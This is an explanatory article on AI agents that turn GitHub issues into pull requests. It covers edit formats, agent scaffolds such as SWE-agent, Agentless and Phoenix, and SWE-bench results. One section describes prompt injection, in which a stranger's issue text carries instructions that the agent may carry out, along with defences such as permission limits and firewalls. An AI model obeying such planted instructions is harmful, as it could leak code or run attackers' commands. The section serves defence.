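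A solution passed Aider's test if the file was valid Python, the new function was about as long as the old method, and the class had shrunk by about the same amount. Aider calls this a basic sanity check and doesn't claim it proves the change correct. All the tasks are of one kind, chosen because they make models lazy, so the scores are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 could edit a file for an ordinary issue.

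### Which formats work best

In Aider's test, the model had to work out the change and then write it down. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested the second step on its own. For each of 1,000 real edits in five programming languages, models received the file before and after the edit and had to write the difference in a given format. A model's answer counted as correct if applying it to the old file produced the new one, ignoring blank lines.

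| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 17% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |

Search-and-replace did best with all the larger models. This looks like the opposite of Aider's result, but Aider used an older model, a different task and much more tolerant matching. Aider's diffs also worked much like search-and-replace, because they had no line numbers and replaced whole functions.

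Glukhov and colleagues also tried a diff that marks lines with the words ADD, DEL and CON instead of plus signs, minus signs and spaces. GPT-4.1 got only 8% of the edits right with this format, though a person might find it clearer. The models in these tests were given the answer and had one attempt each and no tools, so the scores don't predict how often an agent will fix a bug.

*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) supports Sweep's experience with line numbers. Cheng, Cao and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on different edit formats and tested them on five sets of short coding tasks. The copy that rewrote all the code solved 57% on average. The copy that used only line numbers to place its changes solved 14%, or 31% if the input had numbered lines, as in Sweep's third method. Quoting at least three surrounding lines raised the score to 54%, and replacing whole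 functions matched full rewriting. So even a model trained to use line numbers struggled with them, though a much larger one might do better.

### How current agents edit files

Most agents now edit by quoting the old code, with stricter rules than Sweep's. When Anthropic built an agent around Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, string replacement was the most reliable of several methods it tried. The tool makes a change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the model gets an error message and can try again. Under this rule, `start_task` would have caused an error instead of a renamed function.

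OpenAI instead trained its models on its own format. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* describes a diff without line numbers, in which the model quotes three lines on either side of a change and names the class or function if those lines aren't enough to identify the place. The program that applies the diff first looks for an exact match for the quoted lines. If it finds none, it ignores spaces at the ends of lines, and if that fails, it ignores indentation too. OpenAI's current instructions, with examples for GPT-6 Astra, still have the model propose diffs. The developer's program applies them and returns the result to the model.

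The context window is no longer much of an obstacle, since GPT-4.1 accepts a million tokens, over 30 times as many as the largest GPT-4. Rewriting a whole file to change one line is still wasteful. At Lu's rate, a 640-line file takes 16,000 tokens of output. Cheng and colleagues mention that current models still tend to write placeholder comments, but a model that writes only the lines around a change has little code to leave out.

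Copying errors have become less common but still happen. In *SWE-Edit*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran agents with Anthropic's kind of replacement tool on past GitHub issues. With GPT-5, 93.4% of edits went through, or about one failed edit for every five issues. With three other models, Kimi K2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, 76–82% did. The researchers then had the main model describe each change in words, while a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the edit and a second helper picked out the relevant code. This raised the edit success rate for the three models to 94–96%. But the share of issues they resolved rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points, probably because the agents had already been recovering from most failed edits by trying again.

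Sometimes the editor also contributes to a failed edit. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that string replacements failed about 13% of the time in the company's later JetBrains assistant, and that in 77% of these failures the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. One reason was that Claude put spaces on blank lines and the JetBrains editor removed them on saving, so when Claude later quoted its own code, the text no longer matched. After Sweep began removing these spaces from the code before inserting it, and from Claude's record of the conversation, the failure rate fell to 8%.

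An edit format that suits one company's models can work badly with another's. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, _can1357 (2026) planted small bugs in files from React, a JavaScript library, and asked 16 models to fix them with three edit tools. OpenAI's patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed to apply about half the time.

The third tool, which _can1357 invented, uses line numbers again but adds a check. Each line has a tag such as `2:f1`, which combines its number with a short code computed from its contents. The model identifies the line to edit by its tag, so it doesn't have to copy any old text. If the number and the code don't match, the tool rejects the edit, so a miscounted line would usually cause an error instead of a missing `return`. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, fixed 6.7% of the bugs with the patch format and 68.3% with the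 tags. These were simple bugs, such as a swapped operator, and a fix counted only if it restored the original file, so the figures mostly measure how well the model could edit.

The newest models can fail for a different reason. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes failed with the edit tool of Pi, an open-source agent, although older Claude models didn't. In the failed edits he inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last character, but the model had added fields that the tool doesn't have, such as `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected the edit. In one user's session, this happened about 20% of the time. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its models with its own agent, Claude Code, or something like it. Claude Code silently ignores unknown fields, so this training wouldn't have taught the models to avoid them. The errors stopped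 in his tests when he turned on strict mode, which appears to restrict the model to the permitted fields, a kind of restriction that came too late for AutoPR.

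## What changed when agents could explore the repository and run code?

Sweep searched for relevant code, planned its edits and relied on the project's CI to run the code. In 2024, researchers began giving models a terminal instead. In an *agent loop*, the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the output goes into the prompt for the next command. This continues until the model submits a patch or uses up its budget. The model chooses each step as it goes, so it can search again if the first search fails and reproduce a bug before trying to fix it.

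SWE-agent, from Princeton University, was one of the first systems to explore the repository and run code when resolving GitHub issues. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) contains full transcripts of several runs, including one on a small bug in pylint.

### One bug in 13 commands

Pylint is a linter for Python. Among other things, it warns about comments that programmers leave as reminders, such as "TODO", and its `--notes` option lets users choose which tags to look for. A user reported that with the tags `YES` and `???`, pylint found the comment `# YES: yes` but missed `# ???: no`. It ignored any tag that consisted only of punctuation. GPT-4 Turbo, working through SWE-agent, fixed this as follows:

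| Commands | What the model did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Created `test.py` and put the two comments from the issue in it | The new file |
| 3 | Ran pylint on the file | A warning for `YES` only, which confirmed the bug |
| 4–5 | Searched the repository for `--notes`, twice | An error each time, because the search program took `--notes` for one of its own options |
| 6 | Searched for `notes` | 24 matches, 9 of them in `pylint/checkers/misc.py` |
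| 7–9 | Opened that file, scrolled down and jumped to line 122 | The code that builds the pattern for finding tags |
| 10 | Changed the pattern | The updated file |
| 11 | Ran pylint on `test.py` again | Warnings for both comments |
| 12–13 | Deleted `test.py` and submitted | The finished patch |

The old pattern required a *word boundary* (`\b`) after the tag, which is a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character or the end of the text. "YES:" has one between the S and the colon, but "???:" has none. The model replaced `\b` with `(?=\W|$)`, which only requires that no letter, digit or underscore follows the tag.

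The model's patch passed the benchmark's tests, although the maintainers had fixed the bug differently. The maintainers' pattern requires a colon, a space or the end of the text after the tag, so it would miss a comment like `# TODO(anna)`, which the old pattern would have caught. Yang and colleagues warn that the model's patch may have side effects that the tests don't cover. But for tags that end in a letter, the patch behaves exactly like the old code, so it is arguably the more conservative fix.

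The failed searches used up only two commands. Unlike Sweep, the model had evidence that its fix worked when it submitted the patch. But it tested the fix only on its own two-line file and didn't run pylint's existing tests, so the change could have broken something else undetected.

Most successful runs looked much like this one. The most common opening was to create a file, write code in it that triggers the bug, and run it. From about the fifth command, the model mostly alternated between editing and running code, because the first edit often didn't fix the problem. The median successful run took 12 commands.

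### What the interface added

GPT-4 could have done all this in an ordinary Linux terminal, but Yang and colleagues found that it struggled there. Printing a long file fills the context window with irrelevant code. Changing several lines with a standard command such as `sed` takes fiddly arguments, and a successful change prints nothing, so the model has to run another command to check it.

They therefore wrote a small set of commands for the model, which they called an *agent-computer interface*. The file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the number of lines before and after them. A search returns at most 50 results, and if there are more, the model gets a message suggesting a narrower search. The edit command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If a linter finds that the edit has introduced a syntax error or an undefined name, SWE-agent undoes the edit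 and shows the model the error, the failed edit and the original code. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each to save space in the prompt.

The edit command relies on line numbers, which Sweep had stopped using. They were less of a problem here because the model saw the result of each edit immediately and could correct mistakes.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and tested each version with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes from SWE-bench.

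| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No example of a solved issue in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No linter check on edits | 15.0% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |
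| Ordinary terminal only | 11.0% |

The agent often performed worse when the model was shown more text, such as whole files or full histories. A search that showed one match at a time, as many text editors do, led to worse results than having no search commands at all. The model tended to step through every match, which used up its budget. Six runs of the complete version scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so even the smaller drops are probably not due to chance.

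On the full benchmark of 2,294 issues, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo and 10.5% with Claude 3 Opus. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved files and had the model write a patch in one go. On Lite, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.7% of issues with that older method, 11.0% with an ordinary terminal and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The loop therefore contributed slightly more to the improvement than SWE-agent's special commands did. SWE-agent was also more expensive, at an average of $1.67 for each issue it solved, compared with about $0.13 per issue for the older method.

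### How its runs failed

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 failed runs on Lite into categories. Its labels matched their own in 87% of the runs they checked, but they checked only 15. In 52% of the failures, the model changed a relevant part of the code but the fix was wrong or too narrow. In another 23%, it got stuck in a series of failed edits. The remaining quarter includes runs in which the model never found the right file, ran out of money or gave up early. Failure to find the code, which had been such a problem for Sweep, was no longer the main reason runs failed.

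Editing was still difficult. On the full benchmark, 52% of runs included at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57% after the first try failed.

Failed runs also lasted longer. Successful runs had a median cost of $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 commands and $2.52. In one failed run, on the mathematics library SymPy, the model guessed several file names before searching for `class Derivative`, the code named in the issue. It then scrolled through the long definition until the run reached its $4 limit. The researchers doubt that a higher limit would have helped much, since 93% of the successful runs finished before reaching it.

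### Searching by program structure

AutoCodeRover, from the National University of Singapore, also let the model choose its searches, but replaced the terminal with tools for searching the program's structure. Zhang and Fan (2024) argue in *AutoCodeRover* that a repository is more than a collection of files, and that programmers look for classes and methods. Their tool parses the code into a syntax tree, much as Sweep did to cut files into chunks. The model can then request a class, a method or a piece of code by name. For a class, it gets only an outline, which saves space and lists the methods it might need to read next.

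One of their examples is a request that Django, a Python library for websites, include the invalid value in the error message when a user submits an invalid choice in a form. The issue named the class `ModelChoiceField`. The model looked up this class and a similar one, and guessed there might be a method called `clean`. `ModelChoiceField` didn't have one, but the outline listed `to_python` and `validate`. The model read both and chose `to_python`, which raised the error. A second agent then wrote the patch based on the similar class, which already included the value in its message.

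AutoCodeRover needs no tests for this, but if a project has a suitable test suite, the tool can compare which methods the failing and passing tests run and point the model to the most suspicious ones. With GPT-4, it resolved 57 issues in Lite (19%), in about four minutes each. It resolved only three more issues than SWE-agent but cost much less, at around $0.43 per issue. Zhang and Fan judged that about two-thirds of the patches that passed the tests were correct.

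The method suits issues that mention a class or function. It would have been less useful for the pylint bug, where the user knew only the name of an option.

### Agentless, a pipeline that runs code

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the model needed to choose its own steps. They had three objections to agents. Tools take careful design, and a badly designed one wastes calls to the model. Over 30 or 40 turns, the model can easily take a wrong step, and it is hard to find that step afterwards. Models were also poor at recognising misleading information, so one early mistake could spoil every later step. Sweep's founders had preferred fixed steps for similar reasons.

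Agentless always follows the same order:

1. The model sees the names of all the files and picks the most suspicious ones. A search by meaning suggests others, and Agentless keeps three.
2. The model sees the headings of the classes and functions in those files and chooses which to read.
3. It reads their code and picks the places to edit. Agentless repeats this step to get four sets of places.
4. For each set, the model writes 10 patches as search-and-replace edits, which makes 40 in total.
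5. The model writes 40 versions of a test for the bug. Agentless runs them on the unfixed code, discards any that fail to show the bug and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. Agentless runs the project's existing tests on all the patches and keeps those that break the fewest. It then applies the new test and, from the patches that remain, submits the one that the model wrote most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

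With GPT-4o, this resolved 32.0% of Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent resolved 18.3% with the same model.

The result suggests that a loop isn't essential, but it doesn't show that running code is unimportant, because Agentless runs code constantly. Agentless also made 40 attempts at each issue, while SWE-agent made one and submitted it. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times with GPT-4 Turbo, at least one run succeeded on 32.7% of the issues, almost twice the share for a single run. Much of Agentless's lead may therefore come from making many attempts and choosing among them reasonably well. A newer version of AutoCodeRover, which unlike Agentless lets the model choose its searches, used GPT-4o and came within four issues of Agentless's total.

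The new tests were also unreliable. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of these tests passed with the maintainers' own fix. The others would have failed a correct patch. Agentless limited the damage by ignoring the new test if no patch passed it.

### Teams of agents

Other researchers split the work among several agents, each with its own prompt and role. *MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes its roles from a software company. A repository custodian finds relevant files. A manager turns the issue into one task per file and writes a job description for each task's developer. The manager and developers then hold a kick-off meeting, where the developers comment in turn and the manager decides the order of work. A quality assurance engineer reads each change and can send it back. The case for this design is that each agent has a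 smaller problem to solve and a fresh reviewer may notice mistakes the writer missed.

MAGIS resolved 13.9% of a 574-issue sample of SWE-bench with GPT-4, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4 alone. Its score is slightly higher than SWE-agent's 12.47%, but the researchers gave MAGIS more help by telling it which files to change and showing it comments that people had written before the real fix. MAGIS resolved 10.3% without the comments, and 8.7% without both the comments and its reviewer agent.

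Much of MAGIS's eightfold gain over GPT-4 may also have come from producing patches that could be applied to the code. Only 13% of GPT-4's patches applied, compared with 97% of MAGIS's. Among the patches that applied, nearly the same share resolved the issue, 13% for GPT-4 and 14% for MAGIS. GPT-4's patches may have applied mainly on easier issues, which would make this comparison a little unfair to MAGIS. Still, it suggests that the meetings mattered less than the edit format.

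CodeR, another team design from 2024, had separate agents to manage the work, reproduce the bug, edit the code and verify the result. These steps are closer to what SWE-agent did in one loop. CodeR did well on Lite but used about 324,000 tokens per issue, four times as many as Agentless.

| System | Model | Issues | Resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench, all 2,294 | 12.5% | – |
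| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 18.0% | $2.51 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | Lite | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 | Lite | 19.0% | $0.45 |
| AutoCodeRover, version 2 | GPT-4o | Lite | 30.7% | – |
| CodeR | GPT-4 | Lite | 28.3% | $3.34 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | Lite | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| MAGIS | GPT-4 | 574 from SWE-bench, with extra help | 13.9% | – |

Xia and colleagues list these costs. They differ slightly from the figures the systems' developers reported, partly because Yang and colleagues averaged costs only over solved issues.

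### How much the scaffold still matters

With the models of 2024, the scaffold made a large difference. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five strong open-source scaffolds on Lite, all using GPT-4o. The best resolved 147 issues, or 49%, far more than Agentless had with GPT-4o. Together the five resolved 184 issues, but only 52 were resolved by all five. *ReCreate* attributes the best scaffold's failure on the other 37 of the 184 to the scaffold, since the same model resolved them in a different one. Some of this is probably luck, because six runs of SWE-agent with an identical scaffold also resolved many more issues between them than any single run did.

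Since then, very simple scaffolds have caught up. Mini-SWE-agent, a later program of about 100 lines, gives the model only a terminal, which is close to the "ordinary terminal" version that scored 11% in 2024. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues screened by people for unclear descriptions and broken tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent resolved 52.8%, while SWE-agent with its extra tools resolved 63.2%. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent resolved 74.2%, only two points below the best result Google reported with its own scaffold. Changing the model while keeping mini-SWE-agent added 21 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro added almost five more.

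The most careful comparison is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), which ran three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. Two of the scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, have special tools for reading, searching and editing, but the third, mini-SWE-agent, doesn't.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
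| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task itself 32%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. These shares are small partly because all the scores are high, which leaves little variation to explain. All three scaffolds let the model run commands in a loop, so the comparison doesn't cover fixed pipelines like Sweep's.

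The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi but 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, although GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in all three scaffolds. Some things hadn't changed since SWE-agent. The median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one. Runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, after adjusting for run length and some other differences.

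Weaker models still depend on the scaffold and context they are given. In *CodeScout* (2026), which tests three models in three scaffolds, adding context to the issue text helped most when the model was a poor agent. *LAGO* (2026) notes that published scores for a single model range from 25% to 62%, depending on the scaffold and on how much text fits in the model's context. Comparing two scaffolds by their published scores is therefore risky. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) makes the same point and adds that scores also depend on spending caps and step limits.

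Training is probably one reason for the shift. A benchmark issue that comes with a working copy of the project and tests can also be used to train agents, and Dan and colleagues mention that developers now do this. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts an issue, the tests score its patch, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. A model can learn this way to reproduce a bug first or to recover from a failed search. SWE-agent's designers had to encourage these behaviors with tips in the prompt.

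Such training may not help a model elsewhere. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examines SWE-agent-LM-32B, a fairly small model trained on recorded agent runs, a simpler method than reinforcement learning. On a different task, writing single methods for Django, it beat the original model when both worked inside SWE-agent but did no better without the scaffold. It scored 66.6 when it wrote the method directly, 39.6 with ten steps in SWE-agent and 63.5 with 75 steps. The training seems to have taught it to use the scaffold more than to write better code, though a larger model with more varied training might learn both.

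*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests, but only as an intuition, that extra scaffold complexity brings diminishing returns. The results above are mostly consistent with this, at least for strong models and benchmark issues. A benchmark run ends with a patch, but an issue-to-PR product also has to deal with permissions, reviewers and strangers, so it needs a good deal of other code anyway.

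### From assignment to review

GitHub's Copilot agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, works on a temporary machine and pushes its commits to a draft pull request. According to GitHub, it can take a task from an issue, a pull request comment or a chat. Teams can install the tools their project needs on the machine in advance. Developers can follow the session log while the agent works, so they can see if it has misunderstood the issue before it finishes the patch.

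The developer requests a revision by mentioning `@copilot` in a comment on the pull request. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the commits name the developer as co-author, so later readers can see who requested the work.

Phoenix, an open-source system from Carnegie Mellon University, divides the work among six agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4 (Koech, Adam and colleagues, 2026, *Phoenix*). A run starts when someone adds the label `ai:ready` to an issue. The planner reads the issue and parts of the repository and lists the files to change. The reproducer tries to write a test that fails because of the bug. If it can't, the run continues without one. The coder then writes out every changed file in full, the method that had caused Sweep so much trouble in 2023.

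Next, the tester runs the project's tests. Many projects have tests that already fail, so Phoenix sets its changes aside, runs the tests on the old code, then restores the changes and runs the tests again. The change passes if every test that fails afterwards also failed before. In a trial on 14 real projects, 10 of the 11 whose tests Phoenix could run had failures from the start, so requiring every test to pass would have rejected nearly every change.

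If there are new failures, a failure analyst reads the output and advises the coder, which gets at most two more tries. Phoenix stops earlier if the second attempt is identical to the first. Otherwise, the last agent opens a pull request that refers to the issue and changes the label to `ai:review`. A person can send the work back with `ai:revise`, and Phoenix never merges anything itself. Phoenix has six agents, but it is mostly a pipeline with a repair loop.

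Phoenix resolved 18 of 24 Lite issues, three from each of eight projects. That sample is too small and selective to compare with scores on all 300 issues. In the more informative trial on the 14 projects, Phoenix opened pull requests for 42 recent issues in copies of the repositories. None caused a new test failure, though the researchers could only check the Java projects by inspecting the code. Only about half of the pull requests were sensible fixes. The rest broke nothing because they put generic code into invented files, often `src/core/config.py`, that the rest of the project didn't use.

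Koech and colleagues blame the planner, which ranks files by how many words their paths share with the issue. If no path matches, the planner makes one up. An agent that could search file contents, as SWE-agent did for `notes`, would probably have avoided many of these mistakes. Phoenix had a much better model than SWE-agent and could run tests, but it was still weak at finding the right code because it relied on this simple formula.

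### Why issue text is untrusted input

Anyone can file an issue on a public repository. An agent puts the issue's text into the same prompt as its own instructions, and the model doesn't always distinguish the two. An attacker could therefore write an issue that looks like a bug report but contains instructions for the model, which is known as *prompt injection*. With Sweep, the likely result was bad code in a pull request, which a reviewer could reject. An agent that runs commands may carry out the attacker's instructions before anyone reviews its work.

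Filtering the text can't reliably prevent this, since a harmful instruction may look like an ordinary request. The main defence is to limit what the agent can do if someone misleads it. Copilot's agent responds only to people with write permission and ignores comments from everyone else. A maintainer may still assign it an issue that a stranger wrote, so a firewall also limits the agent's access to the internet. GitHub explains that without the firewall, malicious instructions or unexpected behaviour by the agent could leak code to outside computers. The firewall lets the agent download common software packages, and if it blocks a request, a warning appears in the pull request.

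Phoenix shortens issues to 1,500 characters, replaces code blocks with one-line summaries and removes error traces. Koech and colleagues list this among their safety measures, but they say they did it because long error traces made the model provider's firewall reject requests. Shorter text leaves less room for hidden instructions, but the shortening may also remove what the agent needs most. In the pylint issue, for example, the exact command that triggered the bug was probably in a code block.

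Phoenix also doesn't write to `.github/workflows/`, the folder that defines what GitHub Actions runs. These files are more sensitive than ordinary code because GitHub may run them automatically, sometimes with access to the project's passwords and keys. Changing them could also disable the checks meant to catch a bad patch. GitHub rejects an entire push if it changes even one workflow file without a separate permission, which Phoenix doesn't have. Phoenix therefore silently drops these files and submits the rest, so it can't fix a broken CI setup. If a fix needs both code and workflow changes, the reviewer may receive only the code changes, with no notice that the others are missing.

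## How many real issues do agents resolve on benchmarks?

SWE-agent, Agentless and most later systems competed on SWE-bench, a set of GitHub issues that people had already fixed. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the best model at the time resolved 1.96% of these issues when a search program chose the code it was given. Three years later, Dan and colleagues measured a 99.4% resolution rate on a successor with longer tasks. But agents still fail most of the tasks in some newer benchmarks, where the tasks are larger or the instructions less complete.

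### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django, Sphinx and SymPy. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the changed tests on the code before and after each fix, and dropped every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, or about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

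The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the fix, but not the tests. When it submits a patch, a program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. *Pass-to-pass* tests, or regression tests, pass on the old code, so if one fails after the patch, the patch has broken something else. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, but the median task has 51 other tests that check existing features.

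The score for each issue is all or nothing:

```
resolved(i) = 1   if the patch applies, every fail-to-pass test passes
                  and every pass-to-pass test passes
            = 0   otherwise

resolve rate = [resolved(1) + ... + resolved(N)] / N
```

For example, a resolve rate of 1.96% on the full benchmark means 45 issues out of 2,294.

This method needs little human work because the projects' contributors had already written the fixes and the tests. However, it leaves out any issue that nobody wrote a test for, such as a confusing help page. All 12 projects are popular and fairly well tested, so the scores may not apply to small projects with few tests.

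### One task from start to score

Sphinx generates documentation from the comments in Python code. Its `napoleon_use_param` setting changes how it formats a function's parameters. A user reported that Sphinx ignored this setting for parameters listed under the heading "Other Parameters". The issue included the code that the user thought was at fault and examples that reproduced the problem.

Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to write patches, along with the file that needed changing. The whole prompt came to 1,558 lines. SWE-Llama edited the right function but left out a condition. In simplified form, the two patches work like this:

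```
Reference patch                        SWE-Llama's patch

if the setting is on: new format       new format
otherwise:            old format
```

SWE-Llama's patch gives the user the requested format, but it also changes the output for people who have turned the setting off. One test generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. That test failed, so the task counted as unresolved. SWE-bench gives this patch the same score as an empty one, although a reviewer could have pointed out the missing condition in one comment.

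### Why GPT-4 did badly even with the right files

The first tests in 2023 used a cruder process than Sweep's. Jimenez and colleagues filled the prompt with files found by BM25, a standard keyword search, and the model had to write a patch in a single reply without running any code.

The researchers also tried giving the model exactly the files that the reference patch changes, which nobody would know in advance. In a third version, they showed it only the lines in those files that the patch changes, plus 15 lines on either side.

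| Model | Resolved with keyword search | Resolved with the right files | Patches that applied, with the right files | Resolved with little more than the right lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 47.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 1.74% | 13.2% | 3.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20% | 0.52% | 12.4% | 1.0% |

GPT-4 was expensive, so the researchers ran the first two tests on a random quarter of the benchmark, about 574 issues. GPT-4 resolved none of them with keyword search, though that could easily happen with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. It resolved about 10 when given the right files. irgolic's 20% for AutoPR is much higher, but irgolic was probably working on smaller projects than the SWE-bench repositories, which average 438,000 lines of code.

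Poor search results explain much of the difference between Claude 2's first two scores. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of files, the search found every file that needed changing in about 40% of tasks and none of them in about half. Claude 2's score at that length was almost exactly 1.9%, which is 40% of 4.8%.

Even with the right files, Claude 2 failed on 95% of issues. One reason is that more than half of its patches couldn't be applied to the code. The same was true of nearly seven in eight of GPT-4's patches. Having Claude 2 write out whole files instead of patches lowered its score to 2.2%. Of the Claude 2 patches that did apply, only about one in ten resolved the issue.

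Another reason is that the right files contain a lot of irrelevant code. Hiding most of it roughly doubled GPT-4's score but helped Claude 2 only a little. Similarly, when the researchers raised the limit on search results from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search found more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. In 16% of tasks, the right files were also too long for GPT-4's context window.

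But even when the models saw little more than the lines to change, they failed at least 94% of the time. They had one attempt, couldn't look up a function defined in another file and couldn't run the code to test their fix. SWE-agent removed the last two restrictions in 2024.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

Some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible for any model to solve. For instance, a test might check for a detail the issue never mentioned, or fail because of the machine's Python version. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one independently. The 500 tasks kept after this review make up SWE-bench Verified, released that August.

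The agent's job in Verified is the same as in the original benchmark, but the descriptions are clearer and the tests are fairer. Many of the tasks are small. In one, Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break, and the fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of contamination and remaining faults in the tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

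SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2025, has longer tasks. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), it has 1,865 tasks in total, some from private commercial repositories. Most published scores are for the public part, which has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The agent often has to change several files, and many tasks are new features rather than bug fixes.

On the other hand, SWE-bench Pro's instructions give the agent much more help. People rewrote each issue as a specification with a problem statement, a list of requirements and the names of any new functions. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reproduces one of these specifications, for adding Google Books as a source of book data to the website Open Library. It has around 900 words (6,008 characters) and mentions about 39 names from the code, while the average issue in the original SWE-bench has 195 words.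 Snorkel AI picked this example to argue that Pro's instructions are too detailed, so it may be longer than most, but few people would write an issue like it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly, by six points in half a year. It had little room left to rise by then, since agents were already resolving most of the issues they could.

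OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed four of the 642 remaining tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest model they tested, resolved 87.2%.

| Date | Benchmark | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks | 1.96% |
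| 2024 | SWE-bench, with SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| About August 2025 | Verified, 500 tasks | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% |
| September 2025 | Pro, 731 public tasks | 23.3% |
| Eight months later | Pro | 80.3% |
| October 2026 | Pro V2, 642 repaired tasks | 99.4% |

Only scores on the same benchmark are directly comparable. For example, some of the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% comes from fixing tasks that no agent could pass because their tests contradicted the instructions.

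Dan and colleagues also selected 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Opus 5 resolved 50 of these, while two cheaper models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 5.5, resolved 30 and 27. The best agents can therefore resolve almost any task of this kind if the instructions are complete and the tests are fair.

### New issues and new tasks

The fixes in SWE-bench Pro were public before the latest models were trained, so a model may have learned some of them. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live avoid this by continually collecting new issues from GitHub, since a model can't have learned a fix written after its training ended. Jimenez and colleagues had suggested this way of adding tasks in 2023. But the tasks keep changing, so a higher score in one month may only mean that the issues were easier.

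Engineers can also write new tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 change requests by 17 engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists. They wrote the requests for software they knew well, nearly all of it open source. Most of the code dates from August or September 2026, and nobody had published the requested changes.

The engineers wrote each request as if assigning it to a colleague, describing what they wanted but not how to do it. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. In the original SWE-bench, the reference patch changes 33 lines on average.

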